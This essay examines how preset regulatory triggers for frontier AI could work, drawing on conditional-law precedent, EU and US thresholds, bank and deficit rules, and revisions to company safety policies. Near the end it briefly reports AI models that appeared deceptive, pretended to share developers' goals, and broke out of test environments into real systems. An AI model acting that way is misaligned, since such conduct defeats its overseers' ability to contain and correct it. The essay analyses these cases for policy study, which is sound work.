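Of the 135 models that the test flags, only 40 are dangerous. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%.

About 70% of the alarms are false, even though the test is fairly good, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. A model that passes still has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous.

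Whether 30% is enough to act on depends on the stakes. Suppose that acting costs *C* and fully prevents a loss *L*, which would otherwise follow if the model is dangerous. If the probability of danger is *p*, doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*. Acting is cheaper when *C* < *pL*, which means when

*p* > *C*/*L*.

Karnofsky gives roughly the same rule in words: safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications.

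If a delay costs $1 billion and could prevent a $10 billion loss, the government should delay a model when the chance of that loss is above 10%. It should delay the flagged models and let the others go ahead. Over all 1,000 models, the delays would cost $135 billion, $95 billion of it from false alarms, and prevent $400 billion of losses, so a policy can be well worth having even if most of its alarms are false.

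If the possible loss is $100 billion, the bar falls to 1%. The government should then delay every model, including those that pass, so the test would not affect its decision. If the delay cost $4 billion and the loss were $10 billion, the bar would be 40%, and even a positive result would not justify a delay. This test can change the decision only if *C*/*L* is between about 1.2% and 30%.

A second positive result from an equally good test would raise the probability from 30% to 77%, but only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. Tests that share a contractor, a method or a set of questions may well make the same mistakes.

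The probability also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If only 1% of models are dangerous, a positive result means a 7% chance that the model is dangerous, and if 20% are, it means a 67% chance. Two ministers could accept the same test and arithmetic and still reasonably disagree about what to do. The calculation is most useful for showing them what they disagree about. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. By the *C*/*L* rule, a 5% chance justifies a measure only if it costs less than a twentieth of the loss it prevents. If the measure would prevent only part of the loss, it must cost even less.

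### Who declares that a trigger has been met?

At present, the developer mostly decides whether a trigger has been met. It knows the model best and can act within hours. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* finds that leading companies have named the bodies that make these decisions. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the same companies define the risks, choose the tests and revise the commitments on their own. Mengesha and colleagues add that thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders can't reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

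Incentives are a more basic problem. Until Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, the policy implied that the company would pause development if it reached a higher capability level without the required safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports Anthropic's argument that this gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached such a level. The new policy drops the pause. OpenAI's announcement about Astra shows that developers sometimes declare a threshold met, at least when they expect to be able to carry out the response.

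An outside **evaluator** has less to lose than the developer, but may depend on the developer for access and sometimes for future work. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, depends on developers for access. Evaluators can measure a capability, but it would be odd to let a private testing group decide how much risk a country should accept.

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice for that decision. An **agency** can employ specialists and apply one standard to every company. But it can also be slow to use its powers, as the FDA was with DES, or choose its targets for political reasons, as the FTC may have done when it subpoenaed Anthropic.

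A **court** is more independent, and a judge can sometimes grant an urgent order within days. But judges have little technical expertise and usually depend on the two sides' evidence, so they are probably more useful for reviewing a declaration afterwards. A **minister** can act at once and answers to voters, which makes decisions more legitimate but less consistent. Britain's sudden reversal on leaded petrol shortly before an election shows both effects.

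It therefore seems best to divide the work. Developers would have to report test results immediately, independent evaluators would check them, and an agency would declare whether the trigger had been met. A minister could overrule the agency but would have to publish the reasons. A company could appeal to a court while the measure stayed in force.

### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger starts the response as soon as its condition is met, while a discretionary trigger lets an official decide at that point whether to respond. The EU's computing threshold is close to automatic, because a model above it is presumed to pose systemic risk without anyone first deciding that it's dangerous.

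Automatic triggers save time and are harder for lobbyists to stop. But they act on the test result even when the test is wrong, and people argue instead about whether the condition has been met. If crossing a threshold automatically stops a product worth billions, everyone involved in measuring has a strong reason to find the model just below it. Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk estimates inform decisions without determining them, because the estimates are still so unreliable.

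Officials with discretion can take account of a faulty test, but they can also do nothing. The *C*/*L* rule suggests a compromise. Measures that impose little burden, such as notifying the agency or giving evaluators access, are worth taking even when the probability of harm is low, and they can be automatic. A measure that imposes a heavy burden, such as blocking a release for months, needs stronger evidence and a decision by someone accountable. A government could also have a short delay begin automatically unless a named official publicly cancels it.

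### Are the thresholds too vague to bind anyone?

Much of this assumes that people can tell when a model has crossed a threshold, which critics doubt. Companies can interpret the wording of some thresholds to suit themselves. The test in Google's framework was whether a model could "significantly" enable a non-expert to develop biological threats, and OpenAI's early framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance".

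Experience supports the critics to some extent. Anthropic (2026) admitted that its preset levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't conclude from the tests that the risk was high. The results of a long laboratory trial it supported were also ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic did adopt stricter safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act.

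Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, replies that the alternative to a rough commitment is usually no commitment, because risk management in other industries took decades to mature. He wants companies to publish early versions, use them and correct them, as they do with software. Anthropic, for example, clarified its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 after comments from readers, according to its log of changes.

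The same threshold shows how refinement can weaken a commitment. Anthropic used to have two levels for AI research. If a model reached the lower one, meaning it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had promised to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In February it replaced both levels with a single one, a model that could compress two years of progress into one, and dropped the promise. Karnofsky led that revision, and he is married to Anthropic's president, as he discloses in his articles. His argument for learning by doing is still good, but it's more convincing if the company that has to obey a threshold does not also control the revisions.

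Governments find it harder than companies do to revise thresholds, as Karnofsky accepts, because every change to a law can reopen the political fight. They can make this easier by deciding in advance who may update a threshold. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a full vote of Parliament, much as the members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten its existing limits.

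Vague wording also does less damage when someone other than the company decides whether the trigger has been met. DuPont promised to act on "reputable evidence" about CFCs, but it decided for itself what met that standard and kept making CFCs for more than a decade. The "reasonable expectation" of harm in American law was hardly more precise, but the government decided what it meant and banned CFCs in most spray cans in the late 1970s.

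## Can a law be written now to take effect when a threshold is crossed?

Legislatures can write such laws, and American courts have upheld them since 1813. The EU already has one for AI, which gives developers extra duties once a model's training passes a set amount of computation. The United States also has a threshold, but it is classified and triggers only voluntary steps. The legal obstacles are manageable. Keeping a threshold up to date is harder, and so is having people ready who can tell when a model has crossed it.

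### How conditional legislation works

In a conditional law, the legislature sets the condition and the consequence in advance, and someone else, usually an official, determines whether the condition is met. Constituting America's *Field v. Clark (1892)* compares this to a speeding law, where legislators set the limit and a police officer determines that a driver has exceeded it. Unlike a speed limit, which applies from the start, a conditional law can remain inactive for years.

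A law that takes effect on a finding of fact is safer than one that takes effect when a minister chooses. British ministers often decide when an Act begins, and sometimes they never bring it into force. The Easter Act 1928, which would fix the date of Easter, is still not in force. An AI law that began "on a day the minister appoints" could be delayed just as long.

Findings of fact can also be wrong. In 1810 Congress provided that a ban on trade with Britain would return if France stopped interfering with American shipping and Britain did not. President James Madison proclaimed that France had stopped, relying largely on a letter from the French foreign minister, but France went on seizing American ships. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of law in 1813, in a case about a ship called the *Aurora*, according to Ballotpedia. But Madison had relied on the word of a government that wanted a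 particular answer, and an agency that relied entirely on a developer's own test results would have much the same problem.

### What American courts allow

The leading case, *Field v. Clark*, concerned an 1890 tariff law that let goods such as sugar and coffee enter the country duty-free. The president could suspend the exemption for countries that discriminated against American products. Importers objected that Congress had given the president its lawmaking power. Seven of the nine justices disagreed because, as Levy explains in *Field v. Clark 143 U.S. 649 (1892)*, Congress had set adequate standards for the president to follow.

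In *J. W. Hampton* (1928), the Court upheld a law that let the president adjust tariffs to offset differences between production costs at home and abroad. Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power* quotes Chief Justice Taft's reasoning that each branch may call on the others for help. Congress only had to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the president.

This test is easy to pass. The Court ruled against Congress twice in 1935, both times over the same New Deal law. Coglianese (2019) found that it had rejected every other challenge of this kind, and in 2025 it rejected another, about a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. But the National Constitution Center notes that the justices repeated that legislative power belongs to Congress and to "no other".

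Newer limits mostly concern how clearly Congress grants power. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear wording from Congress before they accept that it gave officials power over a matter of great economic or political importance. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a 1977 emergency law did not let President Trump impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine (King, Farah and Clark, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*, 2026), so it is unclear how broadly courts will apply it.

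That emergency law was also conditional, since its powers begin when the president declares an emergency. The deciding issue was what the president could do after declaring one. The law never mentions tariffs, whereas the laws of 1890 and 1922 that the Court had upheld were tariff laws. An AI law should therefore specify what happens when the threshold is crossed, such as a 30-day delay of a model's release. A power to take "appropriate measures" would be open to the same challenge.

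Definitions need similar care. Since the 2024 decision *Loper Bright*, American judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. If Congress wrote only "dangerous model", judges would decide what that meant. But Congress can expressly tell an agency to decide which tests count, and judges would then mainly check that the agency had stayed within the limits of that authority.

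### How the EU changes a threshold

EU legislators can let the Commission amend non-essential parts of a law through a **delegated act**, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Under *Article 51* (European Commission), the Commission must amend that threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

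The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A developer can ask it to reconsider such a designation after six months, but only with new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

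EU legislators keep more control over delegated acts than Congress has over the decisions of American agencies. Either Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months, extend that period by another three, or revoke the delegated power, according to the European Commission's *Article 97*. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote. Congress has to pass a new law, which the president can veto, so it has more reason to write strict limits at the start.

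The Commission has been slow to use its power to update the threshold. In July 2025 it planned to brief governments on an update, while France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). In October 2025 its research arm published a study of the subject, one of six described in MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold was still 10^25 at the end of July 2026. The Commission must update it "when necessary", but largely decides when that is.

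The EU also considered making a starting date conditional. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the delay of the rules for high-risk AI to the availability of technical standards, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes*. The final law has fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan around but apply whether or not the standards are ready.

### The classified American threshold

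Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The NSA director decides whether a model belongs in it, after consulting other officials. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this part of it to create compulsory licensing.

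Officials finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline. It is unclassified but unpublished, and the tests and the threshold are classified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

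If test questions were public, developers could train their models on them, and foreign governments could learn which attacks the NSA worries about. These are good reasons to keep the questions secret, but weaker reasons to hide the capability the tests measure, which OpenAI describes publicly in its own rulebook. If everything is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA treats one company more gently than another.

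The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors because they don't depend on developers' money. Agencies would still make the final decision. This would add some time, but the centres already have secure facilities and government contracts.

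The order differs from a conditional law because Congress did not pass it and a later president could revoke it, as Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI. It also places no duty on developers and doesn't specify what the government will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. It does settle who makes the finding, which the September accord between Trump and the AI companies left open.

### A model clause

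The illustrative clause below deals with the danger that led OpenAI to place Astra at its Critical level. The time limits are only suggestions.

| Element | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An unreleased model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The agency publishes the kinds of test that count and reviews them every six months. |
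| Notice | A developer whose model passes such a test tells the agency within two days and gives it access. The developer may not release the model before the agency makes a finding. |
| Finder of fact | The head of the agency decides, after hearing from two evaluators who take no money from the developer. |
| Deadline | The agency decides within 14 days of the notice. If it misses the deadline, the trigger counts as met. |
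| What follows automatically | The developer may not release the model and must protect its weights to a published standard. |
| Duration | The delay lasts 30 days. The agency may renew it twice, for 30 days each time, if it publishes its reasons. |
| Early end | The agency ends the delay if new tests contradict the finding or if safeguards reliably prevent the dangerous use. A minister may also end it, but must publish the reasons. |
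| Legislature | The agency reports to the legislature within a week of its finding. Only a new law can extend the delay beyond 90 days. |
| Courts | The developer may appeal immediately. The court rules within 21 days, and the delay continues in the meantime. |

The rule for missed deadlines would probably cause the most argument. If a missed deadline meant that the trigger was not met, an understaffed or politically pressured agency could let a model through by doing nothing. Under the opposite rule, a slow agency would delay harmless models, but only for 30 days unless it could give reasons for a longer delay.

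The finding would come at most 16 days after the test result. On AISI's trend, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows by about 8% in 16 days and fivefold in 332 days, the time Illinois needed for its law. Without a new law, the delay could last at most 106 days, which would seriously harm a company whose competitors release new models every few months.

The clause leaves a developer free to keep using the model internally, where loss of control is also possible. Stopping a model that is already public requires different powers.

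The clause sets a time limit on the delay but not on the law itself. A **sunset clause** makes a law or measure lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This works well for a restriction, because the government has to justify keeping it. But a dormant law with a two-year sunset could expire shortly before anyone needed it. A **review clause** seems better for the law itself, requiring an independent report every two years on whether the trigger still matches the danger.

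As a compromise, the EU gave the Commission the power to amend the AI Act's threshold for five years, with automatic renewal unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must report on the power nine months before the period ends. The quality of any such review depends on the information reviewers have. Congress, for example, renewed the PATRIOT Act when most members didn't know how agencies were using it.

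### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare now and regulate later if necessary, a middle position they call "radical optionality". They start from four assumptions. AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did could arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or which risks it will bring. A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight. The institutions for that oversight take years to build.

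If these assumptions are right, a government that waits for clear evidence will have to act before it has the staff or secure systems it needs. It may also overreact, because poorly informed officials tend to choose blunt measures. The proposal therefore has some appeal even for people who dislike regulation.

The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on preparation. They argue that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the money. This argument is too broad, because it would support nearly any precaution against a large enough danger. Skilled people are also scarce, and those who work on one precaution can't work on another. The case for cheap measures is much stronger. For example, under a reporting rule proposed during the Biden administration, about five companies would each have emailed the government every few months.

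Winter and Bullock include conditional rules among their tools, but they leave out broader emergency powers because governments could abuse them. Much of their programme concerns information and staff, and a government with plenty of both might still lack the legal power to delay a dangerous model. They point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, which seems a good reason to pass the conditional law early too, while there is time to debate it. But legislators would have to agree now on a danger and a response, while they can fund a testing agency without agreeing on either.

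### Stale thresholds

California's vetoed SB 1047 shows how quickly a threshold can go out of date. The bill, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the $100 million figure would have required a new bill, so Winter and Bullock recommend leaving such definitions to an agency. They acknowledge that an earlier draft of the bill was more flexible, and that legislators probably added the fixed dollar figure to reassure startups.

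Thresholds can also cover too many models. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), the EU's computing threshold may soon cover tens of models, while more efficient training undermines it because capable models can be built with less computing and fall below it. One such method is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers.

The best reply is to write the dangerous capability into the law and let an agency update the tests for it. "Can break into well-protected systems" will stay meaningful for longer than a test score or a number of computing operations. But the Commission's delay suggests that permission to update isn't enough. A legislature could instead have independent evaluators recommend new tests every six months. Their list would take effect unless the agency rejected it and published its reasons.

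New tests don't help if legislators chose the wrong danger. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that the AI Act may lock institutions into a course that doesn't match how AI develops, and that the Act doesn't cover risks such as concentration of power. A narrow conditional law does less harm if it targets the wrong danger, because it costs companies little until it is triggered. But governments would need several such laws and would probably still miss some dangers.

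### Staffing a dormant law

Governments can easily cut funding for a law that may not take effect for years. Experts are unlikely to wait for it, especially when AI companies can pay them many times a government salary. Even the EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models with only 36 people in the unit that evaluates those models.

The agency can avoid much of this problem if the restriction is the only part of the law that is dormant. Under the model clause, its staff would test models and revise the list of tests from the first day, even if no model ever met the trigger. Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. This would provide more people, but many of them would presumably work for AI companies, so they should not make the finding themselves.

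Funding is a harder problem, because a later legislature can leave a law in place and cut the agency's budget. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times as much as the United States gives its counterpart, and Winter and Bullock consider even the British amount far too little. Fees from developers would make the agency less dependent on annual budgets. The FDA has charged drug companies such fees since 1992, and critics say the fees have brought the agency too close to the industry.

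## Do governments act when a trigger they set in advance is met?

Governments have usually acted when the response was cheap, already funded, and the people it would hurt could not interfere with it. When following through became expensive, they have tended to delay the response, weaken it or change the rule. AI companies have done much the same with their own safety frameworks. Some triggers worked as written but did little good, because they measured the wrong thing or made people behave worse.

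### Why a good plan may not last

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a government that doesn't want houses built on a flood plain. It announces that it won't build levees there, and if people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this, so unless a law forbids building there, they build the houses and the government then builds the levees. The original plan was best when the government made it but not when the time came to carry it out, a problem economists call **time inconsistency**. It doesn't require foolish or dishonest officials, and Kydland and Prescott show that it can arise even when everyone agrees on the goal.

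An AI trigger can fail in the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government says it will delay any dangerous model that lacks certain safeguards. The safeguards would cost the developer $1 billion. Releasing the model without them would cause an expected $3 billion of harm to other people, and delaying it would cost the country $4 billion in lost services. If the developer finishes the model without safeguards, the minister does better to allow the release than to delay it. The developer can predict this, so it skips the safeguards. If the minister had to enforce the delay, and a delay would cost the developer more than $1 billion, the developer would pay for the safeguards, and there would be no harm and no delay.

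The rule that a government should act when *p* > *C*/*L* therefore leads to bad decisions if officials first apply it at the last moment. They need to apply it when they write the trigger and allow for how developers will respond.

A binding rule is also costly when it doesn't fit the situation. Suppose that, with probability *q*, the developer cannot finish the safeguards whatever it does. The rule then forces a $4 billion delay on the country, while a flexible minister would have accepted the $3 billion harm. On average the binding rule costs

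(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 4 = 1 + 3*q* billion dollars,

compared with $3 billion under a flexible minister. The rule is better if *q* is below two thirds. If the expected harm were only $1.5 billion, it would be better only if *q* were below one sixth. So the case for binding a government's hands is strongest when the harm is large and developers can realistically prepare.

### Bank rules that acted too late

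After a wave of bank failures in the 1980s, critics blamed American regulators for acting too slowly, and in 1991 Congress took away some of their discretion. The new rules depend on a bank's capital, roughly what would be left for its owners after it paid its debts. According to *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, a bank whose capital falls below 8% of its assets, weighted by risk, must submit a plan to rebuild that capital. Two other capital ratios can also trigger this requirement. Restrictions tighten as capital falls further. If a stricter measure of capital drops to 2% of total assets, regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days, unless its main regulator and the federal deposit insurer agree on an alternative and document their reasons.

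This is close to an ideal trigger, with published numbers, escalating responses and a deadline. The financial crisis tested it. From the start of 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell below one of the thresholds. By the end of that period, 270 of them had failed and only 30 had clearly recovered. All 270 failures cost the deposit insurance fund money, although the rules were mainly meant to prevent such losses. As a share of the banks' assets, the losses were about as large as at the 25 banks that failed without meeting the trigger first.

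The main problem was that the trigger relied on a bank's capital, which bad loans and bad management reduce only after some time. Nearly half of the 270 failed after two quarters or less below the threshold. GAO found that loan quality and access to cash also predicted failure, and were better than capital at identifying the banks that failed without meeting the trigger. GAO had already described capital as a lagging indicator in 1991, the year Congress based the rules on it.

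Regulators could have acted sooner, because the rules set only a minimum. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average, but in many cases regulators took no enforcement action or acted only in the last days before the bank failed. Supervisors had also recorded concerns about Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank since 2018 but took no enforcement action before the two banks collapsed in 2023, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). Congress had also ordered the Federal Reserve to write a rule for earlier intervention, to take effect in January 2012, but the Federal Reserve still hadn't finished it in November 2024.

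*Fixing prompt corrective action* reports that failed banks had higher average loss rates under the 1991 rules than before them. That comparison is probably too harsh on the rules, since the 2008 crisis was unusually severe. It also leaves out banks that raised capital to stay above the threshold, which regulators count as a benefit of the rules. A credible trigger works partly by leading people to avoid meeting it, so a study of only the cases where it was met will underestimate its benefits.

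### Deficit targets that moved

The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act of December 1985 set annual limits on the US federal deficit that fell to zero in fiscal year 1991. If forecasts showed a deficit more than $10 billion above the limit, automatic spending cuts would follow, half of them from defence.

| Fiscal year | Original target ($ billion) | Target after the 1987 revision | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
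| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The first cuts, of $11.7 billion, took effect in March 1986. That July the Supreme Court ruled that the head of the GAO, whom Congress can remove, could not order such cuts. A 1987 law gave that job to the White House budget office and raised the deficit targets. By the autumn of 1990 the forecasts implied cuts of more than $80 billion. Congress and President George H. W. Bush agreed on a different budget system instead.

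The law's trigger also had a loophole because it depended on the deficit forecast at the start of the year, not the deficit that followed. Optimistic forecasts therefore helped to avoid cuts, as did moving a military payday into the next fiscal year. An AI law that relied on a developer's forecast of its model's abilities would invite similar tricks.

The threat of cuts under Gramm–Rudman may have helped reduce the deficit, which fell from about 5% of GDP in 1986 to less than 3% in 1989, though economic growth also contributed. But Congress had made the commitment to itself, so the same majority that would have suffered from the cuts could cancel them.

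### The circuit breaker that lasted four days

China's stock-market circuit breaker had the opposite problem, because the authorities carried out the response exactly as planned. From January 2016, a 5% move in the main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the rule's first trading day, and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

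The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors who see a limit approaching rush to sell before trading stops. The two limits were so close together that investors took the first halt as a signal to sell before the second. American exchanges set their limits at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, and they kept the system after the first limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020. Chinese share prices were already falling, so the rule can't have caused all of the panic.

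Developers might react to an AI trigger in the same way. If they know that a test next month could delay their model, they have a reason to release it this month. The model clause in the section on conditional legislation allows this, because its ban on release starts only once a model passes a test. Requiring developers to test every frontier model before release would prevent it.

### The WHO's alarm over Covid-19

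On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a "public health emergency of international concern", its highest level of alarm at the time. Outside China, 18 countries had fewer than 100 known cases between them and no deaths. An expert committee had met a week earlier and split over whether to recommend the declaration, but the declaration still came early enough to be useful.

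The declaration let the WHO issue recommendations, but states did not have to follow them. The next day, Italy declared a state of emergency, and the United States announced that it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China, although the WHO had advised against travel restrictions. Many other states waited, and the independent panel that later reviewed the response called February 2020 a lost month. Britain's first lockdown came 53 days after the declaration.

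Many governments acted only after 11 March 2020, when the WHO called the COVID-19 outbreak a pandemic, a term with no legal force under the International Health Regulations. By then there were about 118,000 cases in 114 countries, so governments were probably reacting more to the spread of the disease than to the word. Most states had not decided in advance what they would do if the WHO declared an emergency, so its declaration in January marked a threshold but triggered no planned response.

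### Flood aid sent before the flood

In 2020 the United Nations tried setting the terms of flood aid in advance for the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. Its emergency fund agreed which forecasts would release money, how much they would release, and which agencies would spend it on what. A ten-day forecast of severe flooding would start the preparations, and a five-day forecast would start the distribution of aid.

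The first forecast met its threshold on 4 July, and the fund quickly released $5.2 million. The second forecast met its threshold a week later. Among other help, the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households by mobile phone. The economist Ashley Pople and colleagues later found that these households were 36% less likely to have gone a whole day without eating during the flood than similar households that had received nothing.

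Floods are an easy case for acting on a preset trigger. The Jamuna floods often, so forecasters have plenty of data, and nobody has a commercial interest in disputing the water level. A false alarm would also have done little harm, because the money would still have gone to poor families. Mistakenly delaying a frontier model for 30 days would have no similar benefit. The flood payments are more like cheap responses to an AI warning, such as sending government testers to a developer at an agreed price. A government could fund those responses in advance and start them when a forecast called for it.

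### How AI companies have revised their promises

Companies' if-then commitments are even easier to change than Gramm–Rudman was, because a company can revise its own policy without a vote in Congress. Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow because the company publishes a log of changes. Most of the table below comes from that log, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

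| Date | Change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more testing, no longer automatically to stricter safeguards | Loosened | The abilities first described would not need those safeguards |
| October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Tightened | Progress could outpace the company's ability to assess risks |
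| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Loosened | Frequent tests left too little time for better ones |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dropped | It added needless complexity |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Loosened | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger |
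| February 2026 | No promise to pause if safeguards are not ready | Dropped | Rivals with weaker safeguards would set the pace |
| February 2026 | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Tightened | More openness and accountability |
| July 2026 | The company must disclose when it removes material from a public risk report | Tightened | It was already doing so |

Several of the reasons are good. But the company loosened its security standard in the same month it first applied the relevant safeguards, and it dropped the pause as the higher levels approached. Time inconsistency would produce this pattern even if everyone involved was sincere.

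Anthropic also had a practical objection to the pause. The old policy implied protections that the company might be unable to provide alone, and a RAND report had described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped governments would act as models reached its thresholds, but says federal action on safety has been slow. Under the new policy, it promises to delay development if it clearly has a lead in highly capable models, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it doesn't match them. Both conditions depend on evidence about rivals that Anthropic may not have. Williams and Freund point out that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

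Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the February change as a broken promise. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Anthropic always called the policy a living document and made the change openly, but people who relied on what the employees said have a fair complaint.

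Other companies have also both loosened and tightened their commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list. Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that in early 2025 Google withdrew a 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, citing competition. Wildeford sees some value in such promises, partly because courts may use common industry practice to decide whether a company was negligent. That protection weakens if the whole industry loosens its practice.

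Carrying out a commitment is a separate problem. Anthropic introduced filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons in May 2025. In August 2026 it disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

The largest test of the new policy came in November 2026. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a share-offering document that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for automated AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress. It was still "evaluating the implications", according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that the company's models had met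 the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private figures, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been met by then.

Anthropic avoided the mistake in the bank rules by taking forecasts into account, since test results show faster progress only after the research has happened. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, some of which the company withheld.

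On 30 November, 20 days after the filing, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy's measures for this threshold include security research, fuller records of AI development and outside review, but not a pause in releases. The company therefore did more than its trigger required, which is some evidence against the view that its commitments mean nothing, but it can end the pause whenever it likes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a pause in AI development itself infeasible and undesirable, and wants a law limiting the speed of AI progress.

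### Have we already ignored the alarm?

Some people argue that the world has already failed to act on triggers it could have set in advance. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what conditions for a pause someone might have written in 2020. Its suggestions include an AI that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' goals, one that breaks out of containment in a toy example, and one with some ability to act as an agent. AI models have now done these things or come close. The post concludes that companies should behave as if they had made the commitment, and pause until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed and companies have put them in place.

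In 2026, models broke out of test environments and into real companies' systems, which strengthens the argument. The argument is also right that people who compare each new model only with the last one may gradually accept something they would once have refused.

But the list was written after the events, so its author could pick conditions that had already been met. Someone writing in 2020 might have chosen conditions that now look harmless. For example, a pause based on the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-2 model would have been a false alarm. In 2019 OpenAI held the model back for months because it feared misuse, then released it in full after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

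The wording is also loose. By 2019, programs that played video games at a professional level already had "some degree of agentic capabilities". In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to be holding the ball, which looked deceptive. A commitment with this wording would therefore have required a pause as soon as somebody signed it. The post's answer is that developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof. This is reasonable for a minor precaution, but less so for a halt of unknown length.

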